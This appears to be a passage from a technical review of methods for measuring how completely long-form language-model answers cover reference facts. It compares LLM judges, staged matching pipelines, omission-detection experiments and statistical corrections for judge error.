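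Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't divide by J. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled facts from the measured recall. For a system whose answers resemble A, that error is −0.16, so 0.44 becomes 0.60. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. A refined version also gave Fiedler the right sign in biology, though at 0.149 it overstated Gemma's lead. The disadvantage is that the average error depends on r as well as on ν and φ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the calibration answers are more or less complete than the test answers, while Rogan–Gladen remains valid as long as the error rates stay the same. I would use prediction-powered inference when people can label a random sample of each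 system's facts, and Rogan–Gladen only when there is good evidence that the error rates are the same in the test answers.

Some evaluators only need to know whether a system's recall passes a threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the threshold to the judge's scale, then add a margin for uncertainty in the error rates. For a judge with φ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a threshold of 0.80 in true recall becomes 0.78 in measured recall, so a system would have to score above 0.78 by that margin to pass. Feng and colleagues found that their test was clearly less able to recognize good systems when the error rates had to be estimated than it would be if they were known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can use different error rates for different kinds of output, which might suit a matcher that handles quotation better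 than paraphrase.

Labels from a poor judge add little information, even when the statistical method is sound. The model in *The RAT* treats each verdict from the judge as a noisy observation of the true label and includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates in the result. For Apertus, von Däniken and colleagues started with 200 fully labelled examples and added 5,000 that only the judge had labelled. The width of the 95% interval for the share of correct answers fell from 0.125 to 0.115, and the average error fell from 0.0232 to 0.0230.

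## Experiments on labelled pairs of facts

A labelled pair is a reference fact (or a short reference answer) and a model's statement, with a verdict on whether the two match. Researchers can run any matcher on such pairs and count its false positives and false negatives separately.

### Re-marking answers that string matching rejected

The answers that Kamalloo and colleagues collected in 2023 are an early example, though their questions mostly had one short answer. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 different answers from 12 systems, using a search engine and without knowing which system had written each one. They disagreed about 202 answers, and a third person settled those.

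Human marking raised the accuracy of every system, by 24 percentage points on average, and changed their ranking. A search-based system called EMDR² led under exact match with 53.2%. Under human marking, it scored 73.1%, behind a version of InstructGPT that had seen 64 worked examples, which rose from 33.9% to 75.8%. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was only 0.23 for exact match, compared with 0.70 for the BEM classifier and 0.75 for InstructGPT used as a judge.

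Half of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected meant the same as the reference answer. Another 20.6% came from list-style questions, and 14% from faults in the data, such as a reference answer that named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group. The newer matchers recovered most of the 493 answers. BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. They helped less with list-style questions, the category closest to fact recall.

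The newer matchers also accepted wrong answers. People rejected 86 answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, and 47 of these contained unsupported information. Of those 47, InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted nine. In one long, confident answer, InstructGPT said Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, a year before he did.

String matching distorts results more for some sets of questions than for others. Wang and colleagues compared it with human marking for five systems. On Natural Questions, it understated accuracy by 5 to 20 points, and the system that people ranked third came last. On TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are names, it understated accuracy by at most 5 points and ranked all five systems as people did.

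### LongRecall's test on three sets of questions

Kamalloo and another member of the 2023 team, Davood Rafiei, later worked with Ardestani on LongRecall, which extends this kind of test to lists of facts. Ardestani and colleagues used three sources of questions:

- **QAMPARI:** the first 500 test questions. The reference facts are names with supporting evidence.
- **RoMQA:** 500 list questions built from conditions such as "occupation = pianist" and "birthplace = Paris". The facts have the same form.
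- **ExpertQA:** 200 answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields. The reference facts are free-form sentences, and the researchers kept only those that experts had rated as relevant and at least probably correct.

GPT-4o wrote the answers for the two list sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for ExpertQA, because GPT models had written the reference answers there and a similar style might have made matching easier.

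The researchers then ran four matchers. The lexical matcher was ARecall for the list sets and ERecall for ExpertQA. The second was the one-prompt mapping, run with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other two were versions of the staged pipeline, one with Gemini 1.5 Flash as its judge and the other with Qwen 2.5 32B. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the correct labels.

The experiments used two samples because labelling every case would have taken too much computation. The standard set has 900 cases and keeps the natural proportions of matches made by all methods, by some and by only one. The challenging set has 300 cases on which the methods disagreed. All figures in the table below are for the standard set, except those in the last column. The "counted/covered" column shows matcher recall divided by matcher precision, which is the number of facts counted for each fact truly covered.

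| Questions | Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 | Counted/covered | F1, challenging set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | ARecall | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| QAMPARI | One-prompt, Gemini | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.56 | 0.28 |
| QAMPARI | Staged, Gemini | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| QAMPARI | Staged, Qwen | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| RoMQA | ARecall | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
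| RoMQA | One-prompt, Gemini | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 3.70 | 0.38 |
| RoMQA | Staged, Gemini | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.65 |
| RoMQA | Staged, Qwen | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| ExpertQA | ERecall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| ExpertQA | One-prompt, Gemini | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ExpertQA | Staged, Gemini | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| ExpertQA | Staged, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

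Staged mapping has the highest F1 on all three sources. ARecall does fairly well on ordinary QAMPARI cases because most names appear verbatim in the answer, but ERecall fails almost completely on experts' prose.

### How far each matcher would shift the score

On QAMPARI, one-prompt mapping counts about 2.6 times as many facts as the answers cover. Ardestani and colleagues also report how often the methods agreed, so the effect on fact recall can be estimated. All four methods agreed on 689 matches, and one-prompt mapping alone proposed another 1,210. It also made some of the 349 matches that two or three methods agreed on. In total, it counted between 1,899 and 2,248 of the 5,687 reference facts as covered, a fact recall of 33% to 40%. Based on its precision and recall, the answers actually covered between about 740 and 880 facts, or around 14%.

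On QAMPARI, ARecall would have come much closer to the true total. About a quarter of its matches are wrong, but it also misses a fifth of the covered facts, and these errors nearly offset each other, so the ratio of its count to the true number is 1.05. On RoMQA, ARecall counts only three-quarters of the true number, an undercount that validation on QAMPARI alone would not have revealed.

The ExpertQA results show most clearly that a method's F1 is a poor guide to how accurately it counts covered facts. Qwen has the highest F1, but its total is only 59% of the true number because it rejects many real matches. One-prompt mapping has a lower F1, but its total is 93% of the true number. More than half of its matches are wrong, though, so it would be of little use for identifying the facts an answer left out.

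These ExpertQA ratios may describe pairs of facts instead of single reference facts. The table of agreement counts has 3,024 ExpertQA entries for 200 answers, but an answer has only about six claims on average. Some reference facts probably appear in the table several times, each paired with a different generated fact.

### What one-prompt mapping got wrong

On the list questions, Gemini often matched a reference fact to itself. For the Corrow Bridge, it would match "The Corrow Bridge was the longest bridge in the county when it opened" to the same sentence in the reference list, even though the answer doesn't make that claim. Ardestani and colleagues name this as a main cause of the low precision on QAMPARI and RoMQA. Precision on QAMPARI was 0.36, so at most about 810 of the method's matches there were right. If those include the 689 unanimous matches, at least 90% of the 1,210 matches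 that only this method proposed were wrong.

Ardestani and colleagues report no result with a check that rejects such pairs, so their comparison doesn't separate the formatting fault from any difficulty the judge has with two long lists. ExpertQA is probably a fairer test, because self-pairing mostly affects facts that consist of a name and evidence. With the same Gemini model, staging raised F1 from 0.42 to 0.53 on ExpertQA, compared with 0.52 to 0.86 on QAMPARI.

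The typical error on ExpertQA was a topical match, where two statements are about the same subject but make different claims. For example, a judge might accept "Heavy traffic had weakened many bridges in the county" as covering a fact about the corroded deck of the Corrow Bridge. Staging did not remove this problem. One-prompt mapping produced 923 ExpertQA matches that no other method made, and the staged version with Gemini produced 844.

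### Permissive Gemini and strict Qwen

To find out where the staged pipeline fails, Ardestani and colleagues examined 50 challenging cases from each source. They found no extraction errors that affected later steps. They report the other errors as percentages of the 50 cases, which correspond to these numbers:

| Questions | Judge | False positives | Covered facts lost by the filters | Covered facts rejected by the judge |
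|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | Gemini | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| QAMPARI | Qwen | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| RoMQA | Gemini | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| RoMQA | Qwen | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| ExpertQA | Gemini | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| ExpertQA | Qwen | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Gemini's false positives were statements that lacked a required date, gave a general category instead of the specific answer, or left out technical details. In the bridge example, it might accept "The Corrow Bridge opened to traffic" as a match for the opening in 1931, or "The county restricted traffic on the bridge" as a match for the ban on lorries.

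Qwen tended to make the opposite error. It rejected valid paraphrases and equivalent professional terms, which is like refusing to match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". It also penalized statements for adding relevant context.

Terminology also caused problems for the filters. Some RoMQA answers used alternative scientific names, and some ExpertQA answers used less common professional terms. On QAMPARI, long generated statements had low embedding similarity to short reference facts, so a few true matches never reached the judge.

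The percentages are shares of all cases, not error rates. Gemini's 14 false positives are 28% of the 50 QAMPARI cases, but only a missing fact can produce a false positive. Gemini's precision and recall on the full challenging set suggest that about 18 of the 50 facts were covered and 32 were missing. On that estimate, φ was about 14/32 = 0.44 for Gemini and 3/32 = 0.09 for Qwen, and ν was about 2/18 = 0.11 for Gemini and 4/18 = 0.22 for Qwen.

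Both judges should make fewer errors on ordinary answers, because the challenging set contains only disputed cases. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for Gemini's 28% is wide, from about 17% to 42%.

A strict judge is suited to finding omissions because it seldom credits a fact that is missing from the answer. Some of the omissions it reports will be facts that the answer paraphrases, but a person can identify these by checking the reported omissions against the answer. A permissive judge credits more missing facts, and finding them would require checking every fact it credited.

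### How far to trust the labels

The precision and recall figures depend on Llama's labels. To check these labels, Ardestani and colleagues labelled 80 pairs from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA themselves, spending about three minutes on each pair.

| Comparison | Kappa, QAMPARI | Kappa, ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Among the human annotators | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen and Llama | 0.72 | 0.70 |
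| Human majority and Llama | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Human majority and Qwen | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Human majority and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Llama agreed with the human majority about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. If half of the pairs were true matches, a kappa of 0.87 would correspond to about five disagreements in 80. Errors at that rate could not explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.91 on QAMPARI, though they might explain some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.91. The RoMQA results depend on Llama's judgments alone, with no human agreement figures to support them.

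When the human and model majorities differed, the humans had usually accepted the match and the models had rejected it, as with the description of Pittston that left out Luzerne County. Strict labels count some of a permissive matcher's matches as false positives, so they favour Qwen over Gemini. Strictness may be an advantage for measuring fact recall, since several of the matches that only the humans accepted do not meet the standard of entailment.

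Llama may also share some of the matchers' mistakes. If Qwen and Llama both accept a false match, the experiment records it as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides evidence that such shared mistakes are common. Three language-model judges assessed cases, mostly ratings of essays and dialogues, that Jev, a classifier-like model, had got wrong with high confidence. They repeated Jev's error in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

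Peng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with stronger judges. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' errors on research reports overlapped by only 16.1% on average. But these judges make few errors. If the figure is the shared part of two judges' combined errors, error rates of 5% to 9% would produce an overlap of only about 4% by chance. The observed overlap is about four times as high, so a language model's labels probably make other language models look somewhat more accurate than they are. ARecall would benefit less from such shared errors.

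All the models in this experiment date from 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the only one tested on one-prompt mapping, was small and cheap even then. The experiment shows that mapping in stages helped a weak judge, but not that a current model would need the same help. Dejl and colleagues got surprisingly good results from a simple end-to-end judge.

### Covered facts that every method missed

The description of the standard set mentions cases matched by all methods, several or only one, but not facts that no method matched. The challenging set excludes these unmatched facts by design. There were 3,314 of them on QAMPARI and 3,126 on RoMQA, 58% of the total in each, and 294 among the ExpertQA entries.

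If the researchers left these facts out of the standard set, as their description suggests, the experiment cannot detect a covered fact that every method missed. Such misses are quite possible. Both staged versions use the same filters, so a fact that the filters discard reaches the labelled sample only if ARecall or the one-prompt judge finds it, and ARecall cannot recognize a paraphrase.

The omission would make matcher recall look too high, but it would not affect precision, because every match a method proposes belongs to one of the sampled groups. If 5% of the unmatched QAMPARI facts were covered, that would add 166 facts to the roughly 800 already known and lower every method's recall by about a sixth. Qwen's would drop from 0.91 to about 0.75, and the ratio for one-prompt mapping would drop from 2.6 to about 2.1. The 5% is invented, but labelling even 200 of the unmatched facts would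 have shown whether the problem is serious.

The challenging set is also limited by its artificial mix of cases. Half of it consists of matches that only one method made, with an equal quota for each method. An equal split of 150 among the four methods would give each about 37, but Qwen made only four such matches on QAMPARI and three on RoMQA. The scores on this set therefore show how the methods handle disputed cases and do not predict their accuracy on typical answers. On ExpertQA, the three methods that use a language model scored higher on the challenging set than on the standard one.

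### Newer checks of judges on single facts

Most later studies check a judge as one step in building a benchmark, so they rarely compare several matchers. Some use much larger samples than LongRecall's 160 human-labelled pairs.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked models five related questions, first separately and then in a single query. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each expected fact was correct in the reply, which is close to the task of finding facts in a long answer. It agreed with a human annotator slightly more often on the long answers (94.8%) than on the short ones (92.0%).

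*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. A program uses word overlap to pair each item in a model's list with at most one reference item, and GPT-OSS-120B then judges each pair. People graded 3,313 items and found that the program had paired 99.7% of them correctly, which suggests that one-to-one pairing can be very reliable when the items are short names, dates or titles.

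Other checks concern related tasks. In *GRID* (2026), people reviewed a judge's decisions about which relations a system had found or missed in texts on computer security. For each of two measures, *AuthTrace* (2026) reports a review of 1,000 decisions about individual pieces of evidence. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers independently judged whether a model's reasoning satisfied 664 criteria.

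| Study | Decisions that people checked | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, judge | 3,313 list items | 92.8% | 0.793 |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5 | The same items | 89.3% | 0.735 |
| *GRID*, recall | 187 | 91.4% | – |
| *GRID*, precision | 191 | 80.6% | – |
| *AuthTrace* | 1,000 for each measure | 91.2% and 88.4% | – |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | 664 criteria | 89.3% | 0.76 |

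As with ALCE's claim recall, agreement of around 90% is less impressive when most of the correct verdicts are "no match". In the ListQA sample, a matcher that always answered "no match" would have agreed with people about three times in four. The agreement figures for GRID and AuthTrace could be somewhat too high, because reviewers marked whether they agreed with the judge's decision, and people may accept a plausible verdict that they would not have reached alone.

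The judge was only 3.5 points better than ROUGE-1, which supports the earlier finding that word overlap can work well for short, nameable facts. Items with several parts were harder for the judge. Its average F1 for the models was 4% below the human figure on simple lists, but 14% below on lists whose items had extra details, such as the recipient and result of an award nomination. This may be because partly correct facts are hard to score, as noted earlier.

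Agreement can also be much lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a test on students' chemistry answers, in which teaching assistants had marked whether each expected point was present. This task is very close to deciding coverage, but the two classifier-like models and three inexpensive language models from 2026 agreed with the assistants on only 76% to 81% of the points. The study does not establish why agreement was this low. The assistants may have followed conventions about what deserves credit that the written criteria leave out, and some of their marks may be wrong.

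Current judges still differ in strictness, as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen did in LongRecall. Peng and colleagues found that leading models made two main kinds of error. They sometimes accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, which produces false positives. They also sometimes added requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording, which produces false negatives. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often accepted near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about factual details.

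Stricter instructions did not reliably make judges more accurate. When Peng and colleagues told six judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction, accuracy on research reports fell by 2.5 to 4.0 points for four of them and rose by at most 1.0 point for the other two.

Two checks of whole answers show how a strict judge lowers a score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters accepted 72.0% of a model's answers to legal questions, while the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers, some for not being specific enough, and accepted only 3% of the incorrect ones. The judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026) had a precision of 96.45% and a recall of 92.68%, which imply that it accepted about 4% fewer answers than were correct. Neither result gives an error rate for single facts, since a judge may reject a whole answer because of one missing detail.

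Repeated runs of a judge now give very similar results. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, although its agreement with experts varied with the wording of the prompt. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran their judge five times on three models' answers, each model's average score moved by less than 0.002, while 10% to 14% of individual answers received different scores. Replacing the judge with a model with only four billion parameters changed one model's average from 0.346 to 0.354. Stable scores make it easier to detect small differences between systems, but a judge that misreads the same kind of fact in every run will also give stable scores.

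## Experiments on answers with known omissions

Researchers use answers with known omissions to test whether a whole procedure detects missing material, whereas a labelled pair tests only one verdict. They either choose an answer that reflects only some of its source texts or delete a fact from a complete answer, then check whether the measured recall reveals the omission.

Dejl and colleagues tested three metrics on answers that reflect only some of their sources. Each metric takes the user's question, the answer and a set of background texts, which the researchers assume contain everything a complete answer needs. It finds the relevant statements in those texts and sorts them by whether the answer covers them. The score is the share covered, which is fact recall measured against a list the metric compiles itself instead of a ready-made one.

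### Three metrics that compile their own list

The entailment-graph metric first splits the answer and the background texts into atomic statements, each containing a single fact. A language model extracts these statements, rewrites them so that they make sense alone, and rates how relevant each background statement is to the question. The program discards background statements rated below 3.5 out of 5. The model then compares the remaining statements two at a time and records which entail which.

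The program turns these results into a graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement it entails. It merges statements that entail each other, so a fact found in two texts counts once. A background statement is covered if a chain of arrows leads to it from any statement in the answer. With a statements in the answer and c in the background texts, the model has to make

2ac + c(c − 1) comparisons,

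which is 2,360 for 10 statements in the answer and 40 in the texts. Every chain also starts from a single statement, so the graph can't combine two statements from the answer to cover a fact such as the Corrow Bridge's opening in 1931.

The question-based metric avoids this problem by keeping the texts whole for longer. A language model writes questions about the facts in the answer and the background texts, then removes duplicates and irrelevant questions. It answers each remaining question separately from the evaluated answer and from each background text, and rates how firmly the text supports each reply. The program drops replies rated below 2 out of 5. For example, the model could read the whole bridge answer and reply "1931" to the question "When did the Corrow Bridge open?" The model then compares only replies to the same question, which takes far fewer comparisons. The program builds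 a graph from the results as before.

The end-to-end metric puts the question, all the background texts and the answer in one prompt. The judge reasons step by step, then lists the covered and uncovered statements separately, noting which texts contain each statement. The metric has no separate extraction step and uses no graph.

### Testing them on one-sided answers

The *WikiContradict* dataset contains pairs of Wikipedia passages that contradict each other. For one pair, the question is whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. It does according to one passage and doesn't according to the other, so the answer "yes" omits one side. Dejl and colleagues used 1,200 model answers that people had labelled as reflecting both passages, one or neither.

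The measure of success is the label match rate, the share of answers whose score fits the label. The score must be 1 if the answer reflects both passages, 0 if it reflects neither, and anything in between if it reflects one. This tests the score's size only loosely, since a metric that always returned 0.5 would match every answer reflecting one passage. In the Office example, the end-to-end metric lists one covered statement and two uncovered ones, while the question-based metric lists one covered and five uncovered, including two about Windows 11, which the question doesn't mention. Both outputs match the label.

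For a stricter test, Dejl and colleagues took 500 facts from *ConflictBank*, each with one text that supports the fact and three that support a false alternative. Each answer is a single sentence stating either the fact or the alternative. Half of the match rate depends on exact conditions. The answer's score must be 1 against a text that agrees with it, 0 against one that disagrees, and between 0 and 1 against all four texts together. The other half requires only that the score be higher against agreeing texts than against disagreeing ones. A constant score of 0.5 would give a match rate of only 0.1.

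The researchers ran every metric with five open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 17Bx128E and Qwen 2.5 72B. The best end-to-end version used Llama 4 and averaged 0.85 over both datasets, while the best question-based version used gpt-oss-20b and averaged 0.81. The entailment graph did worse than the other two metrics with every model on both datasets.

The end-to-end metric's lead over the question-based one was less consistent. The end-to-end metric did better with four of the five models on *WikiContradict*, but on *ConflictBank* the question-based metric did better with three models and worse with one. The end-to-end metric's average match rate also varied more with the choice of model, with a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five models, compared with 0.009 for the question-based metric.

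### Where the errors came from

Dejl and colleagues examined the lists of covered and uncovered statements for 50 *WikiContradict* answers, because a match rate doesn't show whether those lists are right. They did this without knowing which metric had produced each list. They used the best version of each metric and counted an output as wrong if it contained even one error.

| Metric and model | Fully correct | Main errors | Stages responsible |
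|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, Llama 4 | 88% | Statements in the wrong list; relevant statements missed | A single prompt |
| Question-based, gpt-oss-20b | 66% | Relevant statements missed; duplicates | Writing and refining the questions; sometimes comparing the replies |
| Entailment graph, Llama 4 | 48% | Statements in the wrong list; relevant ones missed and irrelevant ones included | Comparing statements; relevance filtering; extraction |

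The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 76% to 94% for the end-to-end metric and 52% to 78% for the question-based one. The human verdicts agreed with the label match rate on 81.3% of outputs.

The end-to-end and entailment-graph metrics both used Llama 4 in this check, so a difference between models can't explain the 40-point gap. Dejl and colleagues attribute the graph's errors mainly to comparing statements without their surrounding text. The question-based metric put fewer statements in the wrong list, probably because the model could read the full text when answering the questions. But a set of questions can omit some facts and cover others twice.

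The end-to-end metric had trouble with long texts. When Dejl and colleagues reviewed some *ConflictBank* outputs from gpt-oss-120b, they found that the metric sometimes failed to match a statement in the background text with an equivalent one in the answer because the wording differed. The question-based metric usually extracted the same reply from both texts.

### Why one model scored both 0.83 and 0.71

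Dejl and colleagues then measured the completeness of new answers. They gave each of the five models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, with three web texts per question, and told it to answer comprehensively. The answers from gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83 on the end-to-end metric and 0.71 on the question-based metric.

The researchers think the question-based metric scored lower because it covers finer details in the background texts. For example, if the end-to-end metric lists 12 facts and the answer covers 10, the score is 0.83. If the question-based metric asks about the same 12 facts plus five minor details, and the answer includes two of those details, the score falls to 12/17, or 0.71, even with no matching errors.

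The experiments didn't test this explanation. Duplicate and irrelevant questions could also have changed the score, and the two metrics used different models as judges. Both metrics ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last, but the gap between the two models was 0.10 on the end-to-end metric and 0.05 on the question-based one. A recall of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it.

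### Deleting and inserting facts

Tests with contradictory passages check whether a metric detects a missing side of a dispute, but deleting a fact from a good answer is closer to an ordinary omission. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged answers in 22 ways and asked language models to grade them. Of the 483 factual changes, 69 deleted an important fact. When GPT-4 Turbo graded one answer at a time, it did not lower its score for 54% to 76% of the factual changes, depending on the prompt. When it was also given the original answer, it gave full marks to only 11% of the damaged ones.

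Some of that improvement came from stricter grading overall. When given the original, GPT-4 Turbo also withheld full marks from 37% of answers with changes that should not have lowered their scores, such as paraphrases. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to 1% of the factually damaged answers, but to only 13% of the harmlessly changed ones. The results combine deletions with false statements, so they don't show how well the judges detect omissions in particular.

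In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied clinical notes that AI systems write from consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one that either lacked a fact (298 pairs) or contained an added or altered fact (202 pairs). A language-model judge received the consultation transcript and one note at a time.

Across eight prompt designs, the judge scored the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, counting ties as half. For pairs with omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The design that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes.

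Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder for the judge to detect than added claims because an omission leaves no text to check. The same pattern appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. Deletions were much harder for the models to identify than insertions, though it helped considerably to mark where the gaps were. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of correct answers and found that models noticed extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

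Deleting every trace of a fact is difficult. In the complete notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove a fact entirely passed verification. The 293 omissions in the main test include 57 in which a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere. A matcher measuring fact recall should count such a fact as covered, so the overall figures understate how well judges detect what this report calls an omission. The best of the eight designs was still weak when the fact was completely gone, ordering 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% overall.

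### How an average hides a missing fact

Even with a perfect matcher, a score may barely change when an important fact is deleted. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to remove or falsify the most important information in answers to 6,733 questions, and found that existing precision and recall scores were insensitive to these changes. The nugget lists averaged about 12 items for questions with a single correct answer and 24 for open-ended questions, so losing one item would lower recall by about 0.08 and 0.04 respectively.

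The deletions often removed more than one fact. The shortened answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, lost its whole opening sentence, including his band and his role as a medicine man. The average number of statements in open-ended answers fell from 29.0 to 20.0. The scores on these answers therefore don't isolate the effect of a single missing fact.

Fox and colleagues had the same difficulty with averages. Their staged procedure extracted about 38 facts from each transcript and checked them against the note. Average coverage was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with omissions, so a threshold could not separate them well. Fox and colleagues then used the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a fact graded as critical. This rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while an average-coverage threshold that flagged equally few complete notes caught 7.6%.

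### Changing the source instead of searching the answer

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested a method that doesn't search the answer for the fact. They replace the fact in the source text with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and leave the summary unchanged. A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source. If X is the original source, X′ the altered one, S the summary and ℓ the average log-probability per token, the effect of the change is

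Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A summary that contains the fact should become less probable when the source no longer supports that fact, so a small Δ suggests an omission. The researchers average Δ over up to three alternatives.

The experiment used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. Guessing gives 0.5. Exact matching scored 0.512, word overlap 0.609 and a DeBERTa entailment classifier 0.640. The new method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four models.

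Much of this advantage may come from wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used a single alternative and subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases in the source, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. A summary that paraphrases the fact could therefore be mistaken for one that omits it, the same false negative that lexical matchers produce. The method also needs the source text and a model whose token probabilities are available. The comparison included no strong current judge, so it doesn't show that searching the answer is generally a poor approach.

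### Giving the judge a list and asking about each fact

The whole-note judges in the study by Fox and colleagues had no list of facts to check, so their poor results don't measure how well fact-by-fact matching works. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also asked judges for overall ratings of completeness, and compared those ratings with clinicians' verdicts on medical chatbot answers. On one of its two datasets, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.56.

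Fox and colleagues added a list in stages, using the same judge model on 151 pairs held out from development. Each percentage is the share of omission pairs that the judge ordered correctly.

| What the judge did | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|
| Scored the whole note | 57.0% |
| Scored the whole note with more room to reason | 67.0% |
| Scored the whole note with a list of facts | 63.4% |
| Scored it with the list and more room to reason | 69.9% |
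| Marked each fact on a similar list as present or absent | 78.6% |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 57.0% to 78.6%. Most of the rest comes from requiring a verdict on each fact. The paper describes the checking stage as a single call per note in one place and as one call per fact in another, so the result is evidence for using separate verdicts but not necessarily separate calls.

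The staged procedure may have had an advantage because it extracts facts from the transcript, as Fox and colleagues did when they built the test. But a simpler procedure with different prompts did equally well, ordering 80.1% of the same pairs correctly.

A single call can also work if the judge goes through the facts itself. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote a prompt telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. With this prompt and enough room to reason, the judge flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes. The staged procedure with the critical-fact rule flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively, and cost about ten times as much for a single note. Its advantage was that each flag identified the missing fact.

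None of these flagging thresholds worked well on real notes from commercial products. The staged procedure flagged 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had found no errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be correct, because real notes leave out many minor facts.

### Why one-prompt mapping did badly in LongRecall

The end-to-end metric's success seems to contradict the LongRecall experiment, where one-prompt mapping had a lower F1 than either staged version on all three question sets. The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has varied those differences one at a time.

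Longer lists probably make one-prompt mapping harder. In the full RoMQA dataset, questions have 108 correct answers on average. But Ardestani and colleagues report 5,415 reference facts for 500 RoMQA questions, or only about 11 each, roughly the same as for QAMPARI, so their experiment doesn't show what happens with 100 facts. Staging helped least on ExpertQA, which has the shortest lists. List length may explain this, but ExpertQA also differs in having free-form facts. The end-to-end metric had trouble with the long *ConflictBank* texts, which also suggests that length matters.

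The input format is a more specific explanation. Much of the one-prompt baseline's low precision on the two list datasets came from pairing reference facts with themselves, which is possible because the judge receives two lists. The end-to-end metric gives the judge prose and asks it to sort statements into covered and uncovered, so the judge cannot make this error. It could still mistake material in the background texts for part of the answer, but the human check found errors of any kind in only 12% of outputs. Self-pairing does not explain the false topical matches on ExpertQA, however.

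Lost context explains why the entailment graph failed, but it doesn't explain why one-prompt mapping failed. LongRecall's staged method also compares extracted facts, but it allows compound facts and lets the judge combine several candidates, whereas the graph splits facts more finely and compares them only in pairs. The question-based metric also has several stages, and its results came close to those of the end-to-end metric. Results for one staged design are therefore weak evidence about how another will perform.

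The choice of judge model may affect the size of the difference. Ardestani and colleagues tried one-prompt mapping with only one model, and Dejl and colleagues found that the end-to-end metric depended heavily on the model. But a weak judge can't fully explain LongRecall's ranking, because the same Gemini model did better in the staged version. A better judge can't fully explain Dejl and colleagues' opposite ranking either, because the end-to-end metric beat the entailment graph with all five models.

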